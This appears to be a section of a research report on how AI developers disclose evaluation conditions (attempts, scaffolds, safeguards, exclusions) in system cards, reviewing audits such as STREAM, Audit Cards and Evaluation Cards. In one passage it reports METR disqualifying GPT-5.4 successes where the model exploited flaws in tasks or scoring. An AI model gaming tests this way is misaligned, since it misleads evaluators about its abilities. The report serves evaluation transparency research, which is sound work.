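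The official guidance is less specific. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to voluntary practices that covers both language models and agents. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that testers consider publishing results for individual tasks, which would make missing tasks easier to spot. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. But it treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because two agents with the same average score can behave very differently. One may fail the same 30% of tasks every time, while another fails a different 30% on each run.

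In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, published further guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its one recommendation that would help with elicitation is that testers who adjust their method between runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance does not cover agent tests or safeguard tests, and for agents it refers readers to the NIST draft and several other documents.

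OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest list for agent tests. It recommends that reports disclose the harness, tools, safeguards, reasoning setting, attempts, retries, tokens, running time and cost. They should also explain how the testers handled successes that the model got by cheating. Its example is METR's test of GPT-5.4, which initially put the model's time horizon, the length of task it could be expected to complete at a given success rate, at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tasks or their scoring. Readers need both figures to see how much the estimate depends on the reviewers' judgement. The list has no scoring rubric, though, and OpenAI addresses it to outside evaluators, so it doesn't commit the company to the same disclosures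 in its own system cards.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined the code of 50 popular repositories for training and testing models and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. The paper split one repository in two, so it scored 51 entries. The software dropped failures without any visible count in 31 entries, included them in the score in 11, and logged them somewhere else in nine. A developer using this software may not know how many runs are missing from its own results.

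Masters and colleagues propose that testers publish the record of every run along with a "drops manifest", a list of what each reported score leaves out and which filters the tester applied. Other researchers could then rescore the same runs under a different rule. When Masters and colleagues changed only the definition of a pass on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the pass rate for the same work fell from 34.2% to 13.3%. Theirs is the only one of these proposals built around exclusions, but it requires far more disclosure than a system card usually contains. Testers may redact records if they declare what they removed and why.

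### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have three main reasons to withhold details. Some details, such as a working method for bypassing safeguards or test questions about making a weapon, could help attackers. Others have commercial value, which is why the Seoul commitments include an exception for sensitive commercial information and why OpenAI makes its own list "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because the questions may end up in later models' training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), concludes that only withholding a large share of the questions would substantially reduce this contamination.

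These are good reasons to withhold questions and attack methods, but they apply to very few of the test conditions that readers need to know. Learning that a developer ran a test 16 times, dropped six tasks or switched off the output filter would probably not help an attacker, and it wouldn't reveal any test questions. There is a stronger case for keeping the scaffold secret, since it may be both valuable and useful to an attacker, but a developer could still disclose its general design and the limits on tokens and time. McCaslin and colleagues had also consulted advisers, some of them familiar with testing at the major companies, and adapted or removed the criteria those advisers flagged as sensitive. Developers should therefore be able to publish most of what the standard still requires.

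McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation for the rest. A developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing points if it confirms in the report that it shared that specific detail with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and if that party provides a statement about it. A general remark that an institute had access to the model wouldn't be enough. The standard doesn't specify what the statement should contain, and its reporting template has no field for one.

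Suppose a developer reports a low score on a biology test and keeps its scaffold secret. An institute that has examined the scaffold could attest that it was at least as good as one a skilled attacker would build. Readers would then have more reason to treat the low score as evidence that the model's ability is limited. But the attestation wouldn't help them compare the score with a rival's score from a different scaffold, or help other researchers find flaws the institute missed. Reed and colleagues argue for more detailed public reporting partly because it lets a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

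An independent party can do more by running the test itself. METR's downward revision for GPT-5.4 came from its own evaluation, so it supports outside testing but doesn't show that an institute could find similar problems by reading a developer's notes. Outside testing also handles contamination well. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme, announced in July 2026, that scores models on data their developers can't see. The questions stay secret, and the public doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of its own test.

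Attestation also depends on the attester having enough time and independence. According to McCaslin and colleagues, some past releases left only hours or days to consider test results before deployment, which is little time to examine a complex scaffold. Staufer and colleagues name non-disclosure agreements and intellectual property as obstacles to reviewing evaluations. Their template would at least require the attester to disclose who chose it, who paid it and what access it had, which readers would need to know to decide how much weight to give its statement.

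## What did item-by-item audits of frontier reports find?

In October 2025, two months after STREAM came out, Reed and colleagues used it to grade three of the most detailed model reports of that spring, and found large gaps in all of them. The three were OpenAI's (2025) o3 report, Anthropic's Claude 4 report and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report. On the tests for which the paper gives counts, the reports met, at least in part, between a quarter and just over half of the applicable criteria, and none earned any credit for describing elicitation. Six months earlier, Staufer and colleagues had scored 20 evaluation reports against their Audit Cards template. Those reports usually explained what the testers had tested, but rarely what access the testers had or who had chosen them.

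### How the STREAM comparison worked

To qualify, a report had to be public, contain information relevant to STREAM and describe a model that was at the frontier when it was released. Its developer also had to have voluntarily committed to testing for chemical and biological risks. For practical reasons, Reed and colleagues limited themselves to three reports, one per company. OpenAI's is dated 16 April 2025, Anthropic's 22 May and Google's 27 June, so none of the developers could consult the published standard.

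This selection favours companies that report well, because some others had published no report on their flagship model or had written too little about chemical and biological tests to allow a comparison. The results therefore describe close to the best reporting in the industry in spring 2025.

For most tests, two of the paper's three authors separately assessed every applicable criterion element by element. Each noted the relevant text, table or figure, decided whether the report satisfied the criterion fully, partly or not at all, and wrote a short reason. All three authors then met to review the marks, settling most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. They sent each company's safety team a summary of the company's marks and considered any objections before finalizing the results. Reed and colleagues published their reasons in a spreadsheet alongside the paper, so a developer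 or another auditor can contest a single mark without redoing the whole audit.

Unlike with the other two reports, only one analyst marked the Gemini 2.5 Pro report before the group meeting, because time was short. All three authors then discussed it in detail, but a lone analyst is more likely to overlook a disclosure, and colleagues who start from someone else's marks may not look for it again. Gemini also scored lowest of the three. But Google's safety team had a chance to point out anything overlooked, and the gap between Gemini and the other two is probably too wide for a few missed details to explain.

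### The scores

STREAM has 28 criteria, or 23 when each set of alternatives is counted once, which matches the total in the paper. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 were each met, at least in part, by one or more tests in the three reports. Eight of those 16 were each met in full by at least one test. No test met any of the remaining seven, even in part.

The paper calls this combined result "Best Current Practice". It takes the highest mark that any test in any report achieved on each criterion, so it scores higher than every real report. If three developers each disclosed a different third of the required details, Best Current Practice would be 100%. Something similar happened with the Virology Capabilities Test, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Best Current Practice includes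 both, although no single report did.

The counts for individual tests are much lower. They also include partly met criteria, which earn only half a point under STREAM. Reed and colleagues don't give point totals, but the counts limit what those totals could be, because the reports fully met only eight criteria anywhere.

| What Reed and colleagues marked | At least partly met | Share | Possible score in points |
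|---|---|---|---|
| Best current practice | 16 of 23 | 70% | 52% |
| o3, ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 | 55% | 28–48% |
| Claude Opus 4, best test (LAB-Bench) | 11 of 23 | 48% | 24–41% |
| o3, long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% | 18–36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best tests | 5 of 19 | 26% | 13–26% |

Even o3's ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, can't have earned half the available points.

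Two of the denominators look reversed. OpenAI turned ProtocolQA into an open-ended test, so STREAM's three grading criteria should apply and bring the total to 23. Anthropic's LAB-Bench questions are multiple choice, so their total should be 20. The paper uses 20 for OpenAI and 23 for Anthropic. Reed and colleagues may have had a reason for this, but switching the totals would put Opus 4 ahead by 55% to 48%, so the figures aren't reliable enough to rank OpenAI against Anthropic.

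Comparing reports with best current practice is still useful for finding details that developers could easily add. If one company has published a confidence interval for a virology test, its competitors will struggle to argue that doing so is dangerous or commercially damaging. Some of the missing details, such as the number of questions or the human scores, were already in the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so developers only had to copy them.

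### What none of the reports disclosed

Reed and colleagues discuss three of the seven criteria that no report met: an example question from each test, a detailed enough description of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The case study on example questions examines a private test that Anthropic used for Opus 4, with 33 questions about biological weapons written by staff at the consultancy Deloitte. Anthropic set its threshold at 27 questions answered as well as experts or better. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, and two earlier Claude models had managed 18. The report describes the subject as specific steps in making a weapon, but it doesn't specify whether the questions asked for isolated facts or a worked-out plan, or whether they had clear right answers. A score of 17 out of 33 could be reassuring or worrying depending on these details. Anthropic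 also thought the scoring was unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

One example question would have cleared up much of this. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers redact sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study. Publishing a single question also carries little risk of contaminating future models' training data. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an earlier critique of OpenAI's o1-preview report, had already pointed out that OpenAI shared no example questions from a test of tacit laboratory knowledge built with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. OpenAI also evaluated o3 with a tacit-knowledge test from the same partnership.

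Omitting the conditions that would change a conclusion, which Reed and colleagues call "falsification" conditions, matters most when results disagree. Anthropic published thresholds for most of its tests of Opus 4, and the results fell on both sides. The model crossed the threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test and on one of two long virology tasks, but fell well short on Deloitte's questions. In a trial where people drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon, those with access to Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. It decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, and released the model with them.

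The decision was cautious, but a reader still can't tell what combination of results would have led to the opposite one. Reed and colleagues want developers to publish an indicative set of results that would point to a higher risk than expected. Developers could revise the set later, and Reed and colleagues don't think they need to bind themselves to a formula. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more recent proposal for reporting AI evaluations, includes a similar requirement that testers register their thresholds and decision rules before a run and document any departures.

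### Attempts, safeguards and model versions

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing credit on elicitation even though both described parts of it. OpenAI said it had tried custom training, scaffolds and different prompts "where relevant", and warned that stronger elicitation might produce higher scores. But this general statement covers all its dangerous capability evaluations, so a reader can't tell from it which of those methods produced the score on a particular biology test.

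Anthropic gave more detail about individual tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it showed the model ten worked examples (ten-shot prompting). It gave models search and research tools for knowledge tests, but noted that it ran LAB-Bench without search or bioinformatics tools. It also reported the number of attempts for some tests, including the long virology tasks, in which a model works through the steps of acquiring and designing a virus. Opus 4's best score in five attempts on the first task was 0.83, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.8. On the second, it scored 0.72 at pass@5. The text gives no average scores, and the average on the first task might have been below 0.8.

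On a set of "creative biology" questions, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 averaged 0.45, and scored 0.81 when only its best answer from 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. This is about as good as disclosure of attempts gets, since it includes both scores, the number of attempts and Anthropic's reason for preferring the average.

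OpenAI's written descriptions of its four biology tests don't give the number of attempts. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI reported its multiple-choice biology questions as consensus@32, which normally means the model answers 32 times and the most common answer counts. The institute lists no comparable detail for Google DeepMind. OpenAI was much more exact about cybersecurity in the same report. It ran each hacking challenge 16 times and reported pass@12. On a simulated network, it ran 30 trials at each of three levels of help, from only a goal to partial solution code. An audit of the cyber tests could therefore have rated OpenAI's reporting of attempts more favorably.

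On safeguards, OpenAI distinguished its helpful-only models from the versions it planned to launch. The helpful-only o3 scored above 20% in every category of the long-form biorisk questions, while the launch candidates refused every question about operational planning. On ProtocolQA, the only version of o3 to beat the median human expert was the helpful-only one with internet access.

Anthropic used helpful-only models "when available", so a reader has to check each test's description to learn whether one was available. Claude Sonnet 4's score on the second virology task combined work from a helpful-only version, which did the part that the main model refused, and the main model, which did the rest. On the first task, the final versions of the Claude 4 models outscored the helpful-only versions. Removing refusals therefore doesn't always reveal a model's full ability, which is a good reason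 to report scores for both versions.

The model version can be just as hard to identify. Anthropic's scores on the second virology task are the highest from any of several snapshots, so they may not describe the model that customers received. OpenAI's comparison scores for older models such as o1 came from the latest versions of those models and could differ from the scores it published at launch. Google explained in a footnote to an earlier card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", and that the latest version was "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06)". Anyone who had recorded a score under the old name could easily have attributed it to the wrong model.

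Anthropic disclosed more about elicitation than Google did, but neither received credit for it, probably because STREAM gives none for disclosures that fall below its minimum. This rule makes sense if the purpose is to decide whether an outsider could properly scrutinise the test, but it hides differences between reports that fall short.

Many of these gaps would take little space to fill. In a 2026 account of its tests on an unreleased model, SecureBio gave the checkpoint, the reasoning setting and the number of benchmarks in one sentence.

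### Two benchmarks that were easy to misread

The other two case studies show how a missing detail can change what a reader concludes from a correct score. The first is the tie between o3 and o1 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which disappeared when SecureBio required every right answer instead of one. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling, hiding the difference between the two models. OpenAI's results fit this explanation, since even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average of 40%.

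SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI can't fairly be blamed for not following it. Because OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, the format may not explain the whole change.

A month later, Anthropic used the harder format and set its threshold at 22.1%, the average score of human experts. A reader comparing the reports would have found two human averages for what looked like the same test, one nearly twice the other. Because the formats differed, the models' raw scores were not comparable across companies.

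OpenAI reported a similar change to ProtocolQA much better. It explained that it had rewritten 108 multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, that this made them harder and more realistic, and that 19 PhD scientists had taken the new version as a baseline. It also warned that online discussion of the original questions might have contaminated the results.

In the second case, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models, so its chart showed a model somewhat better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with human expert scores from published papers. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. For someone worried about biological weapons, learning that a model roughly matches experts is very different from learning that it improves a little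 on earlier models.

The redrawn chart also has a flaw, which Reed and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini's virology score came from the easier format of the test but the human score came from the harder one, which makes Gemini look stronger against the experts than it should. OpenAI's 40% average for the easier format would have been a closer match, though perhaps not exact. The mismatch doesn't affect the other five comparisons.

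### How far the STREAM results reach

Three reports from one season can't represent an industry that releases models every few weeks, and Reed and colleagues don't suggest that they do. Covering only benchmarks limits the comparison at least as much. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* estimates that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. By that estimate, the comparison covered most of Google's tests but less than half of Anthropic's. It left out expert red teaming and the planning trial that weighed heavily in Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. Developers may report those better or worse than they report benchmarks.

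The marking also depends on judgement. All three authors had helped to write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion was meant to capture. That should have made them consistent, but their results don't show whether people new to the standard would mark the same way. The paper doesn't report how often the two analysts disagreed before they met. Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could mark some items differently or reject some of the criteria. Small differences in the counts therefore deserve little weight, but the absence of any example question is much harder to dispute.

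They recommended that others repeat the exercise on newer models, but nobody appears to have published a STREAM comparison of 2026 system cards. Their impression that reports have become more detailed over time remains unconfirmed. The closest follow-up, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), reviewed the documents for GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4. It found that OpenAI had the most extensive safety-evaluation sections and Anthropic the most granular reporting on the system as a whole. That review compares the topics each document covers, which is a much looser test than checking whether the document reports the number of runs behind a particular score.

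### The Audit Cards survey

In a broader but less detailed audit, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, 13 by developers and seven by outside testers such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. They gave each report a 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine components: the six types of information in the Audit Cards template, plus justifications, assumptions and limitations.

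| Component | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| Evaluation scope | 1.25 |
| Methodology | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review mechanisms | 1.10 |
| Auditor identity | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Resource access | 0.35 |
| Process integrity | 0.15 |
| All components | 0.86 |

Resource access is the component most closely related to test conditions. Only seven of the 20 reports disclosed anything about it, and none earned more than the minimal score. Only some reports described their scaffolds in detail.

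The reports scored worse on process integrity. Only three included any information about how the testers were selected, what conflicts of interest they had or what contracts they worked under. All three came from developers, and they mostly described arrangements with the people who provided human baselines rather than with the testers. The seven reports by outside testers scored zero, which is concerning because much of the case for outside testing rests on independence. A zero means that readers couldn't rule out a conflict of interest from the report, not that the tester had one.

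The average for review mechanisms overstates how much review the reports described, because that component also includes executive summaries and definitions of terms. Only six reports mentioned any kind of review, and five gave the public a way to submit corrections. Twelve described the testers' expertise, but only three gave their background. None explained what would make its findings out of date, such as further training or a change to the model's tools.

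Overall scores ranged from 0.22, for reports by Mistral and DeepSeek, to 1.44 for Google's paper on Gemini 1.5. Google's other three documents scored 1.00, 0.67 and 0.56, so the company behind a report was a poor predictor of how much it contained. Google had the best report in this survey but the weakest in the STREAM comparison, though the two audits examined different documents and looked for different things, and a long research paper has more room for context than a model card. Reports by outside testers averaged about 1.0 and those by developers about 0.8, a modest difference given how few reports there were.

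A three-point scale can't separate reports very finely. Eight reports got full marks for discussing limitations, but Staufer and colleagues saw large differences in quality even among the fuller discussions. Cohere's report on its Aya model, for instance, discussed problems with prompting and reproducibility. The survey is better evidence for the broad pattern, that access and integrity score far lower than everything else, than for any report's exact rank.

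One of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed attributed some of the missing information about testers to a lack of time and a belief that the technical details were enough to show a test's quality. Official guidance did little to counter that belief. Of the 21 governance frameworks they examined, eight called for disclosure about process integrity and only two for disclosure about resources and access. None of the six company policies among the 21 covered access. The Seoul commitments scored on only one of the nine components, evaluation scope.

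## What do large-scale and automated audits show?

Reed and colleagues checked three reports by hand. Software can check more than 100,000 results, and the largest audit of this kind found in June 2026 that nearly every score lacked at least one basic setting. But the software usually reads a database record that someone copied from a document, so the results don't show whether the developer or the person copying left a setting out. Most of the records also describe scores published by leaderboards and outside testers. The large audits are therefore better evidence about public benchmark scores in general than about frontier system cards.

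### How Evaluation Cards works

The largest of these audits is *Evaluation Cards*. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of people working on AI evaluation, published it in June 2026 along with a website that it keeps up to date. The coalition takes the results from a public database instead of testing models itself. According to *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), contributors fill the database by converting logs from three widely used testing programs, scraping leaderboards and copying scores from papers. They leave out any setting they don't know, and the database accepts these incomplete records because a stricter standard would exclude many existing results.

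The coalition's software then matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and groups the results by model, benchmark and metric. In June it had 101,955 results in 50,461 groups. For ordinary tests, it checked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum output length. For agent tests, it also checked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one required setting was missing from 96.5% of the groups. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent result included the plan or the limits.

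The EvalEval Coalition has since changed the test. According to its *How the four signals are computed*, the website now checks up to eight setup items, and a record passes an item if it contains any one of several related fields.

| Setup item | What a record can give | Which results need it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Temperature or another sampling setting | Tests where the model writes its answer |
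| Reasoning budget | Reasoning effort or token allowance | Runs known to involve reasoning |
| Output length | A limit on tokens or messages | Tests where the model writes its answer |
| Harness | Name of the testing software or scaffold | All |
| Harness version | Version of that software | All |
| Context handling | How the scaffold shortens a long history | Runs known to involve an agent |
| Test set | The subset used, or the number of tasks | All |
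| Attempts | Number of attempts or runs | Runs known to involve an agent |

By 11 November 2026 the website covered 134,652 groups, and 78% of them were missing at least one applicable item, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*. Output length (77%) and decoding (76%) were missing most often. The drop from 96.5% to 78% doesn't show that reporting improved, because the database had more than doubled and the test had changed. In June a record failed if it didn't include a temperature, but now any one of three sampling settings is enough.

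The eight items cover the scaffold's name and version, and partly cover exclusions. They don't cover safeguards, so the check treats a score from a helpful-only model the same as one from the released version. The check for attempts applies only to agents, so a developer can pass without disclosing that a multiple-choice score came from 32 answers to each question. The software skips the agent items when nothing in a record indicates an agent, so describing an agent's scaffold triggers the check for attempts. A developer who never mentions an agent avoids that check but may still fail for not naming a harness.

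### What a blank field means

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outside tester. On average, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none. *Evaluation Cards* concludes that developers disclose less than outside testers. That may be true, but the zero could also come from how contributors make the records. The converters copy settings automatically from a tester's logs, while someone who takes a score from a developer's table may copy only the score. The record would then omit the temperature even if the developer gave it in an appendix.

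The project's accuracy checks don't settle this, because they only tested how its software handled names. The software correctly handled 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names, in samples of 200 each. The researchers had refined the matching rules on the same database, so the software may do worse on new names.

Two scores can seem to conflict because they were wrongly matched to the same model. The paper lists two scores for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test: 20.9% from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and 61.8% from the testing group Arcadia Impact. Different test conditions might explain the gap, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

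The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* describes an undisclosed detail as "a claim intentionally not made". But a blank in the database doesn't establish intent, because the contributor may have left the detail out. Elsewhere, the guide does warn that the tool doesn't replace an audit.

The totals also depend on which sources the database includes. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of rows did not record the platform on which the tester ran the model. When they gave each of 31 source formats equal weight, the figure fell to 73%, so a few large sources with sparse records probably account for much of the difference. Frontier developers contribute little to these totals. In November, 92% of the website's groups were third-party results. In June, only 27 of the 213 results listed for GPT-5 came from OpenAI.

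The June paper's other headline figure is a median completeness of 10.7% for benchmark documentation. Completeness is the share of 28 fields, such as a benchmark's goals and known limitations, that the project has filled in. Many of those fields come from descriptions that another program generates with a language model, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a description. Among the benchmarks used for GPT-5, those with a generated description were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. The median therefore mostly reflects how few descriptions the project had generated, and is weak evidence that benchmark designers documented their work badly.

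### Language models as markers

*AI Transparency Atlas*, from December 2025, partly solves the problem of details stated elsewhere. For each checklist item, its software searches the web for model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then read the results and independently label the disclosure "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label is used. Assessing 50 models this way cost less than $3.

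The checklist adds up to 100 points. Safety evaluation is worth 25 points and critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, are worth 20. Basic facts about the model are worth 15, as is information about its training data, and four smaller sections share the remaining 25. *AI Transparency Atlas* scores xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta at about 80%, and smaller providers between 40% and 65%. Developers lost the most points on deception, hallucinations and child safety, which are worth four points each. Across 50 models, they lost 148 of a possible 200 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety.

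None of the 36 items in its scoring table (23 according to the text) covers the scaffold, the number of attempts, the excluded tasks or the safeguards in force during a test. An 80% score is therefore compatible with the much lower marks that Reed and colleagues gave. A developer could plausibly earn all five points for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by describing its tests at length without reporting how many attempts the model had.

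The paper calls the software validated because it ran on models of several kinds. That shows it can process varied documents, but not that its marks are right. Agreement among the three language models doesn't show this either, since they all use the same search results. If the search misses an appendix, all three will probably mark the detail as absent. A broad search can also cause the opposite mistake, where a developer gets credit for something that appeared only in someone else's blog post.

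A better check would compare the labels with those of human experts who had read the same documents. A related task is assessing whether AI systems comply with regulation. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) found no standard way to measure how well language models do this, and offers 120 excerpts of technical documentation for testing them.

The Atlas paper recognises that developers might write to score well, but argues that this would be hard because the language models check for substance as well as a heading. *Evaluation Cards* warns more frankly of "safetywashing", in which developers treat a high completeness score as proof of good testing. The EvalEval Coalition gives no grades or pass marks for this reason, though it concedes that it can't fully prevent this misreading. Its *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers* adds that a result may be reproducible in principle without anyone having reproduced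 it.

### Claims and the evidence for them

An auditor can also check whether the evidence supports a document's claims. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a study for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. Mahule judged 38.1% of them well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3% rated well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

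The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford University benchmarking project. These documents are very different from frontier system cards, so the 26.3% figure can't be applied to the safety claims of Anthropic or OpenAI.

Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% around the overall figure, almost exactly what one would expect from 412 independent claims. But the claims come from only 92 documents, and a card with good evidence for one claim probably has good evidence for others, so the true uncertainty is likely larger. The range also does not account for errors in the marking.

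Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* comes closer to auditing frontier developers. It examines 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. Chaudhury could directly verify about 13 of the claims (21%) using only the information released with each one. Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept. Scoring three claims differently would move the result by about five percentage points.

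The results of both studies depend on what the auditor counts as a claim. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and found that one publisher made this claim differently across six model cards with the same underlying evidence. Three cards stated it in prose, two only set a pair of scores side by side, and one had it only in a table cell, so an auditor who collected only sentences would have missed half of the claims.

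### A scoring sheet for agent tests

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) is a much smaller audit that covers the conditions of agent tests in more depth. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began with two SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model, about ten points apart. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't decide which to cite.

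They then scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older non-agent benchmarks. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five fields, and its overall score was the average of the fields that applied.

| Field | What a paper should disclose | Agent papers | Older papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold, prompt, tools, stopping rule and software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
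| Inference settings | Model, sampling, date and how the tester combined attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time and money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | How many tasks failed for each reason | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models, and none got full marks for the harness. Seven partly described the scaffold and tools but didn't identify the exact software environment with a digest, a code that changes whenever the software does. The harness score of 0.44 is above the agent average, which would fall to 0.36 without it, contrary to Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that the harness field lowers the average. The gap between the two groups comes from cost, benchmark identity and the breakdown of failures.

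One person did the scoring in a single pass, and some of the marks are hard to reconcile. The papers on SWE-bench and AgentBench, a set of eight agent environments, both reported greedy decoding (always taking the model's most likely next token) and one attempt per task, and neither named the software used to run open models. Yet AgentBench got 1 for inference settings and SWE-bench got 0.5, apparently because AgentBench explicitly gave a temperature of zero. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three marks.

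Reading by hand can also miss details stated elsewhere. Moghadasi and Ghaderi read each benchmark's code repository as well as its paper, but the online copies of the papers for OSWorld, a test of computer use, and MLE-bench failed to load. They scored those two papers from the abstract and repository alone, and found more of the relevant detail in the repository. Some details they marked as missing may therefore be in the papers.

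Twelve papers are too few to represent the field, but a larger audit found similar gaps. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) examined 55 papers on systems built from language models. They found that 75% reported no controls for randomness, such as a fixed seed, and 61% gave no record of the intermediate steps.

The scoring sheet would suit agent tests in system cards well. It has fields for how the tester combined several attempts and whether the tester ran the full set of tasks. It also has a field for the test date, because a company can change the model behind a name without announcing it. An auditor would need to add a field for safeguards.

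Moghadasi and Ghaderi warn that a paper could get full marks even if it used the wrong benchmark or tested a model that had trained on the answers. They attribute the gaps they found to omissions rather than false statements, and think automatic record-keeping would help more than stricter peer review. To show how this could work, they wrote patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source harnesses save the test's settings at the end of each run.

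## How do company scorecards grade the reporting of test conditions?

Company scorecards contain some evidence about test conditions, but readers can't tell from the final grades which companies disclosed them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most detailed evidence. The institute's staff noted how nine companies had elicited their models' abilities, and a panel of reviewers considered those notes when assigning a broad grade for risk assessment. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, four of which concern evaluation method. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether the makers of 30 AI agents had published any safety tests.

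None of the three scorecards gives a separate grade for reporting the scaffold, the number of attempts, exclusions or the safeguards in force, but each collects information on at least some of these conditions.

| Condition | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AI Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Notes with examples | Only if the company released its code | The product's own tools, not those used in a test |
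| Attempts | Notes with examples | Only if the company released its code | Not covered |
| Exclusions | Missing types of test, and a few missing tasks | Not covered | Whether there are any safety results |
| Safeguards | Notes on models with fewer refusals | Whether the company measured the effect of its safeguards | The product's guardrails, not whether they were on during a test |

### What the AI Safety Index records

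For the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the fourth edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. It used public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. One indicator in the risk assessment domain covers how clearly a company explains its elicitation. The staff wrote a short note on each company's flagship model but did not score the indicator separately.

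| Company and model | Attempts and computation | Scaffold | Models with fewer refusals | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Extended thinking; ten trials per challenge on Cybench | Virology agents with search and biology tools; a simulated Firefox process | Weapons and AI research tests | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | pass@12 from 16 runs on hacking challenges; pass@4 on protein binding | Linux machines with hacking tools; agents with a computer and browser | Given to outside testers | C+ |
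| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | "Deep Think" reasoning mode | METR's "Modular" scaffold; a custom controller for cyber tests | None noted | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | pass@1 to pass@30 on Cybench; ten runs per task on an AI research benchmark | Agents with command-line and Python tools; a method for shortening long histories | Weapons and social engineering tests | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None noted | None noted | Dual-use capability tests | D- |
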